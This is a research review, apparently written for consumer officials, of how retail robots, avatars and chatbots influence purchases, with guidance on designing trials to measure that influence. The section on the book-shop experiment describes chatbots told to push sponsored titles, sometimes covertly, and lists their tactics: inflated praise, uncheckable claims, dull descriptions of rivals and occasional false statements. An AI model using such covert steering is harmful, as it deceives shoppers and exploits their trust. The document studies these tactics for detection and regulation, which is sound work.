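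The sales comparison has other weaknesses. The robots worked Thursday to Sunday and were absent Monday to Wednesday, so differences between days of the week could have affected the results. Comparing each day with the previous year reduces this problem, but the previous year was 2020, when the pandemic disrupted shopping. The bakery had also prepared to bake twice as many of the recommended breads, which could have raised sales by keeping them from running out.

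The department store trial came from Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory at Osaka University, which builds androids that closely resemble people. A female android in the store sold 43 sweaters at about $100 each in ten days. *Minami-chan* (2016), a Japanese journal article on the trial, reports total sales of about $4,300.

Later accounts disagree about how the android compared with a human clerk. According to the bakery team and a 2015 Computerworld report on the trial, it served about twice as many customers as the human clerk. Okafuji, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks*, cite the same work as showing that the android made twice the sales of an average salesperson. These claims differ because a clerk can serve many customers but sell to few of them.

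In a follow-up study, *A touch display dialog system with an android in sales situation*, Watanabe, Ogawa and Ishiguro describe an android that sold men's shirts in an Osaka department store for 13 days. It served 295 customers and sold 34 shirts for 610,000 yen, which would have placed it sixth among the 24 saleswomen on the floor, although it had only about a tenth of their range of products and could not move around.

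Customers answered the android by touching a screen, and the replies it offered were part of the sales pitch. When the android asked whether they liked a shirt, the only possible answer was yes. When it was time to buy, the screen listed several ways of saying yes, because the researchers reasoned that choosing the wording would let customers feel they had made the decision themselves. At other times the screen gave replies on the customer's behalf, such as how much they were enjoying the conversation.

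Most customers left without buying a shirt. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that, without a comparison, they cannot tell whether the android, the screen or the shirts produced the sales. The screen should concern a consumer official more than the android, because a retailer could put the same menu on an ordinary kiosk.

Two studies from a Belgian research group compared a robot with a tablet kiosk, which the Japanese trials had not done. *From stopping to shopping* (2021), by Brengman, De Gauquier and colleagues, tested the two in front of a chocolate shop. The robot drew 26 times more interactions, which lasted almost 50% longer. On the robot's days, more people entered the shop, and transactions and spending were higher. This comes closer than most trials to isolating the effect of a humanlike body, although the robot also differed from the tablet in movement and novelty.

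For *In or out?* (2021), De Gauquier, Brengman and colleagues filmed a Belgian chocolate shop for 42 hours, split evenly between a robot outside, a robot inside and no robot. The robot stopped twice as many people outside as inside. More people entered the shop when the robot was inside, but there were more transactions and more spending when it was outside. The bedding shop study found a similar mismatch between stopping and buying.

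The largest reported increase came from a Tokyo shop that sells merchandise from the animation studio Production I.G. In *An Animation Character Robot That Increases Sales* (2022), Matsumura and Shiomi installed a talking robot there, modelled on a character from the series *Ghost in the Shell*. Sales of the series' merchandise averaged 86,450 yen a day over 14 days with the robot, against 40,025 yen over 14 days in summer without it. The increase can't be attributed to the robot's presence alone, because the trial fell in the winter holidays and fans could reserve special merchandise through a phone app and have the robot hand it over.

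The only Nordic trial covered here did not measure sales. Eriksson, Kuvaja Adolfsson and colleagues, in *Customer-Facing Social Robots in the Grocery Store*, placed two robots in a Helsinki supermarket for a week in spring 2024. One displayed the week's offers at the entrance. The other led customers about ten metres to a secret offer, or carried samples around. Most of the 39 customers interviewed were positive. The researchers warn that 18% found the robots unpleasant, but that was three of the 17 people who answered the question.

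### Why the results disagree

The bakery and bedding shop trials are the best pair to compare because they used the same model of robot and shared several researchers.

Where the robot stood explains part of the difference. The bakery's gain came from the robot among the shelves, where customers had already decided to buy something and could easily add another item. The bedding shop had a robot only at the door, where it mostly affects who stops. The chocolate shop is the exception, perhaps because passers-by buy chocolate on impulse and getting them to stop is most of what it takes to make a sale.

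Price matters for a similar reason. The breads that the robot recommended cost about 250 to 350 yen, and customers don't need a clerk's help to choose one. Children drawn to a robot can also help sell bread, whereas they get in the way of selling mattresses. Staff whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that children in the bakery heard the robot praise a bread and asked their parents to buy it. The first bakery paper even suggests that shops target children, while noting the ethical issues. Robots can sell more expensive goods, though. The android sold shirts costing up to 22,000 yen, but it had about 15 minutes with each customer and closed the sale itself.

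Staff behavior may matter as much as the robot's location. Okafuji and colleagues tested this for 15 days in April 2022 in two bakeries, one in Osaka and one in Kyoto. In the first, the robot recommended five breads while the clerks did their usual work. Those breads made up 14.5% of items sold while the robot was running and 15.5% while it was off. In the other, clerks repeated the robot's recommendations aloud and chatted with it, and the recommended breads' share rose from 7.1% with the robot off to 8.6% with it running.

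The gain was modest and came from one shop, and the robot ran at different hours from the comparison hours. Still, the result is consistent with the bedding shop, where clerks and the robot got in each other's way, and with the laboratory finding that a robot persuaded people better when a person in charge introduced it as a helper.

Another difference was that a voice actor spoke for the bakery robot, while software spoke for the bedding robot. A voice actor who can see a customer hesitate sells better than software that pauses and mishears. The bakery results may therefore be better than an autonomous robot of the time could have achieved, and the bedding results may be worse than newer models could achieve.

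The effect of novelty is harder to judge, because nearly all these trials ended within two weeks. The exception is the six-month study in the Osaka bakery, where one robot worked on Fridays and Saturdays. Among weekly customers, 8% of those meeting the robot for the first time said they had bought a bread it recommended, compared with 33% of those who had met it two or three times and 48% of those who had met it more often. Customers who came less often showed no such rise.

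The regulars stayed interested, which suggests that novelty wasn't the whole attraction. But the study relied on 378 questionnaires and had no comparison period without the robot. People who already liked those breads may simply have visited more often on the days when the robot was there.

Most of this research has commercial ties. Many of the researchers on the bakery and bedding trials work for CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company, and Ishiguro co-wrote those papers as well as the android ones. The trials therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated trials would. The animation studio helped design the robot that sold its merchandise. However, CyberAgent's own researchers published the disappointing bedding result, so sponsorship alone does not determine what a trial finds.

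The quality of the comparison seems to matter more. The biggest sales increases came from trials that compared different seasons or different days of the week. The bedding trial, which alternated its arrangements while keeping the promotion the same, found no increase. A robot inside a shop can probably increase sales of cheap goods when the staff support it, but by less than the headline figures.

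### Humanoids in shops since 2025

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to give sales figures for a full-size humanoid. The closest is Aishida's trial of its half-size robots, where sales rose a reported 39% from an unstated baseline. 星島日報 also reports sales of about 2.23 million yuan over the three days. If that is the total for all hundred shops, each averaged about 7,400 yuan a day, of which a 39% rise would account for about 2,100 yuan. Some of the increase may have come from holiday shopping, since China's National Day holiday began on 1 October and the newspaper published its figures on the 5th.

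Six Agibot G2 humanoids worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai shop in November. According to Łysoń, the company reported how many greetings the robots gave and said they fetched or delivered 369 products. Neither number shows whether anyone bought more. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) describes two of the six robots as not good enough to keep their jobs.

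### What happens to the clerks

Retailers have had a financial reason to replace clerks with robots since at least 2015. That year SoftBank, the Japanese company that sold Pepper, offered the robot to businesses for 55,000 yen a month, less than half of what a worker on the average minimum wage earned, according to Computerworld. The saving was less clear in the trials. In Osaka and Kyoto, the researchers employed four voice actors to run two robots, so people still did part of the selling, out of sight.

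Shops that run without clerks mostly use machines that fetch goods. In late 2025, a catlike robot sold souvenirs unattended at Narita airport near Tokyo, in an experiment that JST (2025), Japan's science and technology agency, describes as a response to labour shortages. Customers chose and paid on a touch panel before the robot moved. A Shanghai kiosk with a humanoid clerk works in much the same way, 24 hours a day. Customers order by scanning a code and can receive their goods in as little as 15 seconds, according to 人民網日本語版's *上海に人型ロボットが店員の売店が登場 24時間勤務を実現* (2026), a report on the Japanese site of People's Daily. Such machines threaten the jobs of cashiers and stockroom workers, but they have little influence on what customers choose.

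Robots that recommend products have mostly worked beside people. The bedding clerks saw Sota as publicity, and explaining the goods and closing the sale as their own job. Kubota, Isowa and colleagues noted that robots had not become established in shops, and built an android to help a boutique's salespeople (*Development and Verification of an Onsite-operated Android Robot*, 2020). In the six-month bakery study, the robot explained the rules of the evening discount, which let the only afternoon worker prepare ingredients. In a 2023 Belgian study summarised by Eriksson and colleagues, a robot drew more attention than an employee did, but the employee brought more people into the shop, which gives retailers a reason to keep human staff.

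Some customers might still prefer an AI assistant to a human one. *AI service robots in physical retail* (Choi, Ki and Lee, 2026) reports five experiments on fashion and skincare shopping in which people felt less judged by an AI assistant than by a human one, found it less intrusive and were less likely to leave early. A company donation paid for part of the research, and none of the experiments was a trial in a working shop. Yang, Garnier and Djelassi found the reverse when a robot came towards people. Both results could hold if shoppers dislike both a clerk who seems to judge them and a robot that follows them.

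## What avatars, voices and chatbots do to purchases

Most online sales agents have no body, but some have a face or a voice, many have a humanlike manner, and all use words. The words can influence a purchase separately from the other features. Suppose a chatbot called Mia recommends a frying pan with a joke and a smiling picture. The customer may buy it because Mia is pleasant, or because Mia wrote that the cheaper pan scratches easily. Someone trying to protect the customer would need to change different things in each case.

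An experiment can separate the effect of human traits from the effect of words only if it changes one and keeps the other the same. This is difficult in practice, because a friendlier chatbot usually says different things as well.

### Humanlike chatbots before 2025

The studies in this part are dated. Their chatbots mostly followed scripts, so they could have a human name and tone but could not argue for a product.

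*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 108 samples covering 11,053 people who had dealt with robots, chatbots and other service machines. People who saw a machine as more humanlike were also more willing to use it. The average correlation was 0.35, from 30 results covering 2,160 people. It was somewhat higher for agents without a body (0.38) than for physical robots (0.30).

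A correlation of 0.35 between ratings of humanness and future use means that the two share about 12% of their variation. That is respectable for psychology, but a retailer can learn little about sales from it, because people can be happy to use a chatbot and still buy nothing from it. It is also unclear whether seeming human made people more willing to use the chatbot, since someone who enjoyed the conversation may have rated both highly. Only two of the 30 results came from field studies.

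In the analysis, people who found a machine humanlike also tended to find it useful and easy to use, and those who did were more willing to use it. The link with rapport, a sense of personal connection, was weak and slightly negative. If that holds for selling, a human manner helps mainly by making the agent seem competent, and less by making the customer feel like its friend.

Completed transactions are better evidence than intentions, and Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, measured them. They worked with an American clothing retailer that buys used clothes from its customers. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger asked people what they wanted to sell, made a cash offer and, if they accepted, issued a shipping label. The researchers randomly switched three features on or off:

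- a human name, with casual wording and signs that the chatbot was reading and typing
- a delay before each reply, as if someone were typing 70 words a minute
- a joke just before the offer

Among 323 customers in late 2018, about 2.6% of those whose chatbot had none of the three humanlike features completed the deal. With all three, the share was 10.8 percentage points higher. Each feature was on for about half the customers, so only about 40 people would have met the chatbot with no features and another 40 the one with all three. That means roughly one completed deal in the first group and five in the second.

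A second experiment in 2019, with 546 customers, is more convincing. It tested only the name, the casual wording and the typing signs, and these raised the completion rate by about five percentage points (p = 0.046).

Schanke and colleagues also randomly varied the offer around the usual $3.50 per item. Customers who met the plain chatbot showed no clear response to the amount, but when the chatbot had all three features, an extra dollar per item raised the chance of a deal by about 15 percentage points. The researchers think people judge whether a humanlike agent's offer is fair or treat it as open to haggling. The humanlike features therefore made customers more sensitive to the price as well as more likely to complete the deal. These customers were selling to the shop, though, and people buying from it may not scrutinise prices in the same way.

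Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) found in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* that when customers were angry, a humanlike chatbot lowered their satisfaction, their opinion of the company and their intention to buy from it afterwards. They attribute this to people expecting more help from something that seems human than a chatbot can give. Newer chatbots can give more help, so the effect may have shrunk.

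### Avatars that sell in livestreams

The best sales data on artificial faces come from livestream shopping. Liu Yahui, Yanwen Wang and two other researchers compared sales of 328 products on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site, before and after a fashion retailer introduced avatars. Human presenters promoted 74 of the products, avatars promoted 72, and the other 182 had no presenter. Human presenters raised sales significantly, but avatars did not sell significantly more than having no presenter, according to the abstract in Nanjing Audit University's *Professor LIU Yahui published a paper* (2025). This part of the study was not randomised, so the products that got a human presenter may have differed from the rest.

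The researchers then ran a randomised experiment with an online grocery retailer, adding features to a cartoonlike avatar. UBC's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025), a summary from Wang's Canadian university, reports that letting the avatar answer viewers' questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. A prize lottery raised them by 17% and 70%. A more human voice and appearance helped less, and only the live answers brought the avatar level with human presenters.

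The 25% increase in products sold is probably a safer figure than the 86% increase in revenue. Together they imply that average revenue per product rose by nearly half, which a few large orders could have caused.

The researchers classify live answers as a human trait, but answers also inform viewers. Learning how long the mangoes will keep gives a viewer a new reason to buy or not to buy. A plain text box that gave the same answer might have sold as many mangoes. Neither the avatar's looks nor its voice, the features that clearly concern its humanness alone, made the largest difference.

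Baidu's figures for Luo Yonghao's digital double seem to favour avatars more strongly. The double's stream on 15 June 2025 sold about 55 million yuan of goods and drew more than 13 million views, according to TechNode (2025). Luo's first in-person stream on Baidu's platform, a month earlier, sold more than 50 million yuan and drew 10.75 million views, according to Hong Kong's HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute (2025).

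That works out at about 4.2 yuan per view for the avatar and 4.7 for Luo. The difference is too small to mean much, because all the figures are rounded and come from the company. The avatar also had the advantage of appearing three days before 18 June, the peak of one of China's biggest online sales. The two streams suggest that a copy of a famous presenter can sell roughly as much as the presenter does. They are weak evidence of how well an avatar of an unknown person would sell, because Luo's audience had known and trusted him for years.

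Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Humanlike touches such as interjections helped the platform, while disclosing that the caller was a machine cut responses by about 11%. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue from a field experiment on persuasion that a voice has to fit the social setting where the customer hears it.

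### The same facts with and without a face

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, October 2026) comes closer to separating the traits from the words. In the study, 576 Americans saw pairs of equally priced snacks, shampoos, soaps and fruit, with one product in each pair having less packaging. They chose one product from each pair, which gave them a score from zero to four.

Most of them then had a conversation about sustainability lasting at least five minutes. Some spoke aloud with one of four avatars: a beluga whale, an imitation of the activist Greta Thunberg, an imitation of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. Others typed to a chatbot. All five agents had the same facts about packaging. A control group had no conversation. Afterwards, everyone chose again.

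| Version | Average rise in low-packaging choices | Difference from control, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation (control) | 0.568 | – |
| Text chatbot | 0.621 | 0.002 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.937 | 0.401 |
| Emma Watson | 0.894 | 0.480 |
| Beluga whale | 1.000 | 0.491 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.070 | 0.609 |

The control group, which had no conversation, still improved by more than half a choice. Participants had just answered a long questionnaire about the environment and may have guessed from it what the researchers hoped to see. A company that tested only the unnamed woman would have attributed all 0.937 extra choices to her, although more than half of that rise would have happened without her.

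The comparison between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot matters most here, because both had an ordinary identity, similar instructions and the same facts. The woman's group chose about 0.4 more low-packaging products than the chatbot's group (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), a difference of about ten percentage points on each choice. The researchers had planned to compare avatars with text but had not listed this exact test in advance, so it is worth repeating.

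It is not clear which part of the avatar made the difference. The woman had a face and a synthetic voice, and people spoke to her instead of typing, which may have made them pay more attention. The two agents' wording also differed. The researchers' software, whose labels nobody checked by hand, found language that invited reflection in 84% of the text chatbot's passages and 72% of the woman's. Credibility doesn't seem to explain the gap, since participants gave both agents the same average credibility rating (4.69 out of 7). The agent doesn't seem to need a human face either, because the talking whale did about as well as the three human avatars.

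Participants bought and received nothing, and no avatar made them more willing to donate. About half came back two months later, and some of them had had another session with the same agent in between. Only the whale's group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group. The lead of the unnamed woman's group over the control group had shrunk to about a quarter of a choice, which could be chance. An effect that fades within weeks may be enough for a retailer, since the customer pays on the day.

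### A chatbot told to sell

The text chatbot in that study did no better than silence, but the Kindle experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that a chatbot without a face can have considerable influence. The chatbots in this experiment also had no face or voice, but the researchers told some of them to sell.

The team ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans, who chose from a catalogue of 5,495 titles with an average price of $7.40. Since a random fifth of the titles were sponsored, a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. There were five versions of the shop:

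- **Search:** an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top.
- **Chat, placement only:** a chatbot that showed sponsored titles first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat, persuading:** the same chatbot, with an instruction to steer people towards the sponsored titles.
- **Chat, persuading openly:** the persuading chatbot, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label.
- **Chat, persuading covertly:** the persuading chatbot, plus an instruction to hide what it was doing.

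| Version | Chose a sponsored title | Average detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuading | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuading openly | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, persuading covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

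Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself make a significant difference (4.4 points). Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 points compared with the placement-only chatbot. Both chatbots had the same interface and showed the sponsored titles in the same positions, so the increase came from what the persuading chatbot said. Each chat participant talked to one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2), and the choice of model made no significant difference.

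The warning and the label lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which was not significant either. The open and covert versions ran in February and the other three in January, so comparisons between the two months are valid only if the recruits were alike. That is a reasonable assumption because the same platform supplied both groups under the same screening rules.

### Whether people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who had noticed bias then named the titles they thought the system favoured, and their detection score was the share of those titles that really were sponsored. Everyone who had noticed nothing scored zero.

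Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuading chatbot, and 14.6% of those who used the covert one, reported any bias. Those who became suspicious were usually right, as about 80% of the titles they named in the persuading version and 68% in the covert version were sponsored. Most customers therefore never look for the favoured product, but those who do seem able to identify it.

The low score in the open version is odd, because the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have felt that a seller who declares an interest isn't biased, so they would have scored zero even though they understood the situation.

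### Whether people wanted the book

The chatbots changed which book participants chose. The researchers had predicted that they would also increase the share of participants who kept their book when they could swap it for a dollar, but this share ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across versions, with no significant differences.

Salvi and colleagues conclude from the equal rates that the chatbot really convinced people, because those who had merely given in would have readily taken the money. The rates could also be equal because few participants cared much about any of the books. About two thirds preferred one dollar to a book that cost about seven, and in a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash. It may be easy to steer people between things they barely want. Someone choosing a washing machine has a stronger reason to resist, but would also lose more if persuaded to buy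 the wrong one.

The dollar test allows a rough estimate of the effect on sales. Assuming people kept sponsored titles as often as other titles, about 21% of those who used the persuading chatbot would have ended up with a sponsored book, compared with about 8% of those who used search. The publishers of the other titles would have lost roughly what the sponsors gained.

The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in all three versions that used persuasion. About a third had kept a book at first, so the drop equaled roughly one in seven of those people. It was just as large among people who had received a warning at the start.

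These people may have realised that they had the wrong book, but some may have given up a good one because they were annoyed at having just learned that they were in a study of manipulation. Others who were badly advised may have kept the book out of indifference, so the figure could overstate or understate the harm.

The researchers paid participants the price of the book instead of delivering it because of a practical problem. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so participants made their choices believing they would get the book. One of the three researchers had won a grant from eBay, but no eBay money went into the study.

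### How the chatbots persuaded

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' techniques into eleven strategies. Six of them promote a book:

- praising it more than its catalogue entry justifies
- using its popularity as a reason to read it
- connecting it to the reader's stated tastes
- adding plausible praise that nobody could check against the catalogue
- making claims that the catalogue shows to be false
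- presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality

The other five put people off a book:

- attaching caveats and warnings to it
- describing it so flatly that it sounds dull
- comparing it unfavourably with another title
- adding plausible criticism that nobody could check
- making false criticisms

Three language models labelled every product description in the persuading conversations, and a label counted only if all three agreed. The labels closely matched those of two human readers. The persuading chatbots gave sponsored books inflated praise more often than other books, by 96 percentage points. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes more often, by 65 points, and wrote about 67 more words on each. False claims were rare, with a gap of only three points.

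People were most likely to choose a sponsored title when the chatbot used a negative strategy, either attaching caveats to the alternatives or describing them flatly. Linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes had the third-strongest association. Inflated praise showed no association, probably because nearly every conversation contained it, which left few without it for comparison. The chatbots chose their strategies as each conversation developed, so some readers may have prompted the caveats and also been easier to influence.

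If the pattern holds, it explains why so few people noticed. Shoppers can recognize a sales pitch and discount the praise, but they are much less likely to notice that a description is duller than the book deserves unless they already know the book. The covert chatbot's behavior fits this explanation. It linked sponsored books to readers' tastes about half as often, relative to other books, and almost stopped describing the alternatives flatly. Those changes in wording accounted for most of its lower success rate.

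The experiment covered one cheap product in a single session in a simulated shop, so its results may not apply to other kinds of sale. It may understate what a real advertiser could do, because the sponsored titles were random, while a retailer would promote products that suit the customer. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may persuade better.

### Whether a face would add to the words

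The book experiment showed that a chatbot can redirect a third of choices without a body or a face. Judging a sales avatar therefore requires looking at its instructions as well as its appearance. The same avatar can affect customers very differently in two shops if only one shop has told it to push certain products.

These results don't show that a face is harmless. The avatar study found an effect of about ten points per choice with an avatar and none with text alone, while the book experiment found an effect of 34 points with text alone. The two numbers are not comparable, because one study used packaging and the other used books, and the text chatbot in the avatar study discussed sustainability in general instead of recommending one product over another. Adding a face to a persuasive text might strengthen its effect, make no difference, or weaken it.

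Testing whether a humanlike face strengthens a sales pitch would take an experiment with four versions of the same shop: a neutral text chatbot, a neutral avatar, a persuading text chatbot and a persuading avatar. Suppose the text versions matched Salvi and colleagues' results, 27% for the neutral one and 61% for the persuading one, and the neutral avatar reached 32%. If the persuading avatar then reached about 66%, the face would be adding the same five percentage points whatever the agent said. If it reached 80%, the face would be making the sales talk more powerful, the result that should worry a consumer official most. If it reached only 50%, the face would have put people off, as displays of emotion seem to have done for the robot salesperson Saleshat.

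A fair comparison of text, voice and avatars would have to keep the words the same. The simplest way is to have the model write each reply first, then deliver it as text, as a voice, or as a voice with a face. The match would still be imperfect because people read faster than an avatar speaks. The 67 extra words that the chatbots used on a sponsored book take a few seconds to skim but nearly half a minute to hear, so a technique that works in text might bore a listener.

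*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that runs a commercial voice assistant with or without an avatar, while keeping the voice and replies the same. Researchers could use it to isolate the effect of a face, but not the effect of speech compared with text.

No study published in 2026 appears to have covered all four versions. *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase Decisions* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) comes close. It compares how lifelike invented people, copies of celebrities and copies of experts affect purchase decisions at different levels of intelligence. But all three are digital humans, so the study tests which human identity sells best, not whether a human identity is needed.

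The experiment would also have to be large. Salvi and colleagues needed about 400 people per version to detect a difference of ten points. Detecting five points would take about 1,500 per version, and showing that a face strengthens a sales pitch, rather than only adding its own effect, would take more. That would be expensive for a university, but a large retailer has that many customers in an hour. Companies also have a commercial reason to try the combination. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) argues that advertising rewards companies for making chatbots seem as human as possible.

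## How to measure an agent's influence on buyers

Measuring how an agent affects a particular shop's customers requires a trial in that shop, with customers randomly assigned to encounter the feature being tested or not. *Experiments at the CMA* (2023) describes how the UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), approaches such trials. The CMA first asks whether the result would settle a real uncertainty and whether it can reach enough customers. It also asks whether the answer is worth the resources, since a trial can take six, 12 or even 18 months. A trial with real customers usually also needs the retailer's cooperation.

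### Designing the trial

The tester should first write down which feature the trial will test. For example, a trial can compare how often shoppers choose the more expensive pan when a robot speaks the script and when a screen does. Asking whether the robot sells more is too vague, because a robot combines a body, a voice and a script, and brings a crowd of onlookers. If a language model produces the speech, the tester should also record its version and instructions, because a software update halfway through would change the agent. The CMA aims to put the design, outcomes and planned analysis in a protocol beforehand and to publish a summary where it can. That makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a favourable comparison.

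An agent's measured influence can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two were consultants to it. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no such service, but made no significant difference compared with human replies.

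Comparing an agent with no agent measures everything the agent adds, including help that customers could not get before. Comparing it with a human seller shows whether replacing staff changes what people buy. To isolate the persuasive effect of a body, a face or a voice, a study has to compare the agent with a plain kiosk or web page that presents the same words.

Online, a tester can randomly assign each customer to a version and should show them the same one on every visit. This is rarely possible in a shop, where everyone can see the robot. The tester can instead randomly choose the hours or days when the whole shop has the feature and those when it doesn't. Researchers call this a switchback experiment.

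Switching an agent on and off at regular intervals can give misleading results. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, gives the example of a ride-hailing company that alternates two versions every hour. The period from 8 to 9 a.m. then gets the same version every day, and the company may mistake the effect of the morning rush for an effect of that version. Tossing a coin for each hour or day avoids this. In a shop with strong weekly patterns, the tester can pair two Tuesdays, two Saturdays and so on, and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair has the robot.

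Short blocks of time bring another problem, carryover. A shopper may talk to the robot at 10:50 and buy a pan at 11:10, when the robot is off. Longer blocks reduce carryover, but according to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), precision depends on the number of assignments, so a few long blocks give an imprecise estimate. Hu's solution is to draw the length of each block at random, which cut the worst-case squared error by at least 32% compared with tossing a coin for blocks of fixed length. Shop staff would probably find a list of days easier to follow, and whole days are long enough for most purchases of pans or bread.

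If a retailer has already made a change and cannot randomise it, an official can compare the customers it affected with customers it missed. When an online platform began to label sponsored search results in 2019, the label appeared on its website but was missing from its app for a time. The Dutch consumer authority used the app's customers as the comparison group.

### Choosing what to count

The tester should count purchases among everyone assigned to a version, including people who walked away, and average spending over the same group, with non-buyers counted as zero. Average spending per buyer can fall even when an agent raises total spending, because the agent may attract new buyers who choose cheap products. Fang and colleagues measured both the share of customers who bought and the value of their baskets, and found that the sales gains came mainly from more people buying.

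Returns and cancellations come later, so the tester has to keep counting at least until the cancellation period ends. A retailer can also test whether buyers still want the product once they know how the agent sold it. The dollar offer in the book-choice experiment tested this, and a shop could adapt it by offering every buyer a refund but telling only a random half what the agent was instructed to promote. If more of the informed half take the refund, the information changed some buyers' minds. Without the other half, the tester could not separate regret about the advice from the appeal of getting money back.

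To find out whether customers noticed the promotion, the tester can ask them whether the agent seemed to favour any products and, if so, which ones. The comparison group needs the same questions because some people suspect bias even when there is none. In the ordinary search version of the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that people who suspected bias were correct on only 24% of the titles they named, compared with about 20% expected from guessing.

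### Customers who may be easier to influence

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Older, lonely or indebted customers and children are the groups to check first, since an agent that keeps a lonely customer company or offers credit to an indebted one has unusual influence over them. The tester should choose the groups in advance and measure loneliness or debt before customers meet the agent, because a friendly conversation might change their answers. Online panels tend to include too few elderly people, so the tester may have to recruit more. Trials with vulnerable people or data on personal finances also need an ethics review, which the CMA generally conducts before any experiment.

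Fang and colleagues found larger sales gains among newer, less active and lower-spending customers. These customers may have needed more help or been easier to persuade. The returns and refund tests can help show which, if the tester reports the results separately for each group.

Children can recognise an advertisement and still be influenced by it, so a trial that measures only recognition can miss that influence. The CMA describes a Danish experiment in which 1,463 children aged six to 12 watched videos, some of them commercial, and then chose one of six prizes they might win in a lottery. Three of the prizes had appeared in the videos. A more prominent label helped children recognise commercial videos, but they still tended to prefer the prizes they had just seen.

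To show that an agent affects one group more than another, a tester has to test the difference between the two effects. A common mistake is to rely on the effect being statistically significant in one group and not in the other. Data Colada, a blog by behavioural scientists, lists this among the reasons why weak studies appear to succeed. Suppose a robot raises purchases by 12 percentage points among older customers and 7 among younger ones, each with a standard error of 5 points. The first effect is significant (p = 0.02) and the second is not (p = 0.16). The difference is 5 points with a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily produce it.

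Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agent has no effect on anyone, four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### A two-by-two example

The four-version test for sales avatars also works for a robot in a shop. Suppose a cookware chain wants to know whether its robot's body or its script sells more of a new pan. Customers ask for help at a counter before they know which assistant they will get. The chain then randomly assigns each customer to a robot or to a screen with the same voice, either of which may describe the pans neutrally or follow instructions to push the new one. The table gives invented figures for the share of customers who buy the new pan.

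| | Neutral script | Persuasive script | Effect of the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Robot | 24% | 42% | +18 points |
| Effect of the body | +4 points | +12 points | |

The main effect of a feature is its average effect across the versions of the other feature:

- main effect of the script: (10 + 18) / 2 = 14 points
- main effect of the body: (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 points

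The interaction is how much one feature changes the effect of the other. Here it is 18 − 10 = 8 points, and the body's effects give the same result, 12 − 4 = 8.

If the chain had compared only the persuasive robot with the neutral screen, it would have found a 22-point difference without knowing what caused it. The full design shows that the body alone adds four points, the script alone adds ten, and combining them adds another eight. The body's main effect, an average of eight points, is a little misleading because the robot adds four points when it is neutral and 12 when it is selling. An official who wanted to reduce this robot's influence would reduce it more by changing its instructions than by replacing it with a screen.

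### How many customers it takes

A rule of thumb gives the number of customers needed in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the baseline rate and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. Lehr (1992) published the general form in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*. The general form uses the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) when the outcome is yes or no.

The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and 80% power, which the CMA also generally aims for. At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. With 80% power, the measured difference reaches that threshold 80% of the time. This requires the true difference to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 from zero. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and doubling that, because both groups contribute uncertainty, gives 15.7, or about 16.

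The choice of d matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of customers needed. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) recommends that a tester without earlier results use the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For a retailer, this might be the increase in sales that would pay for the robot. An official might choose a smaller difference, since a slight influence on millions of customers can add up to a large loss.

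*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) uses the average of the two rates for p, which is 25% for a chat study that aims to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. The formula then gives 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.1² = 300 people per group. The 400 people per version in the book experiment match the formula's result for a rate of 50%, where the variance is highest.

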